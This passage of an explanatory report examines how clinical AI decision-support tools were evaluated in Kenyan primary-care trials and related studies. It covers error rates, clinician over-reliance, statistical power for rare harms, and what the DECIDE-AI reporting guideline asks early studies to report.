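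These percentages combine visits where clinicians saw the green mark with visits where they did not. For clinicians without access, the software stored its responses without showing them. Researchers could use these visits as an unaided arm. If clinicians left more errors uncorrected after seeing a wrong green mark than when the same mark was hidden, the mark probably reassured them. Researchers would have to use the first check in each visit, because earlier alerts may already have changed the notes by the last check. This comparison would measure over-reliance in real care without exposing any patient to a planted error.

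Staff at the clinics filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. In three of those seven, the AI failed to suggest a safer alternative. One involved a drug that was unsafe in the first trimester of pregnancy. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the AI's advice actively caused harm. But staff report very few errors this way. They filed only 12 reports for nearly 40,000 visits, while the study's results imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool.

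Clinicians also faced pressure that vignettes lack. Penda tracked how often each clinician finished a visit with an unresolved red alert, told them how they ranked among their colleagues, and coached them to improve. By the end, about 20% of visits with the tool finished with a red alert, compared with 40% of visits where the alerts were hidden. The tracking and coaching probably helped clinicians act on correct alerts, but clinicians could also improve their ranking by following wrong ones. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even after they had documented that the patient was vomiting everything.

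The second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured whether patients got better. It randomized 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit.

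Tests on written cases in Africa had looked more promising. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* describes a study in Rwanda in which language models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale. The study didn't measure what clinicians do with the AI's advice or how patients respond to treatment.

In the Kenyan trial's review of 1,000 red alerts, experts rated 31 responses as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as clearly so. A diagram in the paper connects the quality of the advice to whether clinicians followed it, but the text reports adherence only for all 1,000 alerts combined. The researchers disabled the tool in the control group, so they can't compare these clinicians with others who had the same wrong advice hidden from them. The review also excluded green marks, so it left out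 cases where the AI missed a problem entirely.

University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe, as does the paper's abstract. But according to the paper's discussion, the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm. There were 14 hospitalizations or deaths in the group with the tool and 17 in the control group. If wrong advice had caused one more hospitalization or death per 1,000 patients, the increase would have been only about five, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

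Neither trial tested the effect of explanations. In the version that Korom and colleagues studied, the AI gave a reason with each response, but the comparison group saw no AI advice, so the effect of the reasons can't be separated from the effect of the advice.

### What DECIDE-AI asks of early studies

Before a large trial, researchers usually try a system on a small scale in real care. DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*) is a guideline for reporting these early studies. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, and it drew on the opinions of 151 experts from 18 countries. It mainly covers whether the system is useful on a small scale, whether it is safe, how people use it, and what a larger trial would need.

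Under the checklist reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers should explain how they defined and identified significant errors and risks to patients. They should also report how often errors occurred, what seemed to cause them, whether anyone could correct them, and how they might have affected care. These errors include mistakes by users and faults in the software as well as bad recommendations. In the Kenyan clinics, for example, slow software sometimes delayed the advice, and some clinicians wrote their notes only after the patient had collected the medicines.

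DECIDE-AI asks researchers to describe how they studied human factors, which are the ways people's abilities, habits and working conditions affect how they use a system. Researchers should also describe who the users were and what training they had. They should report how easy the system was to use and how users' performance changed with experience. They should also report how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its recommendations, and when they changed their minds because of it.

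These items would give readers much of what they need to calculate expected harm, but the checklist does not ask for agreement with right and wrong recommendations separately. A study could report ten serious errors and 85% agreement without showing whether clinicians had followed any of the ten. The guideline also does not require a comparison group, because Vasey and colleagues wanted it to apply to many study designs. CONSORT-AI, a similar guideline for randomized trials, also covers the analysis of errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. That review recommends that researchers start documenting how clinicians check, override or act on recommendations before establishing that the model is accurate.

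Early live studies can also show whether clinicians keep using the advice, which vignette studies seldom measure because participants have agreed to read it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested a system called SHAKED in a hospital emergency department, following DECIDE-AI. Clinicians used the system less and less over the four-week pilot. If clinicians open only half of a system's advice, its errors can mislead them only half as often, but they also miss half of its corrections.
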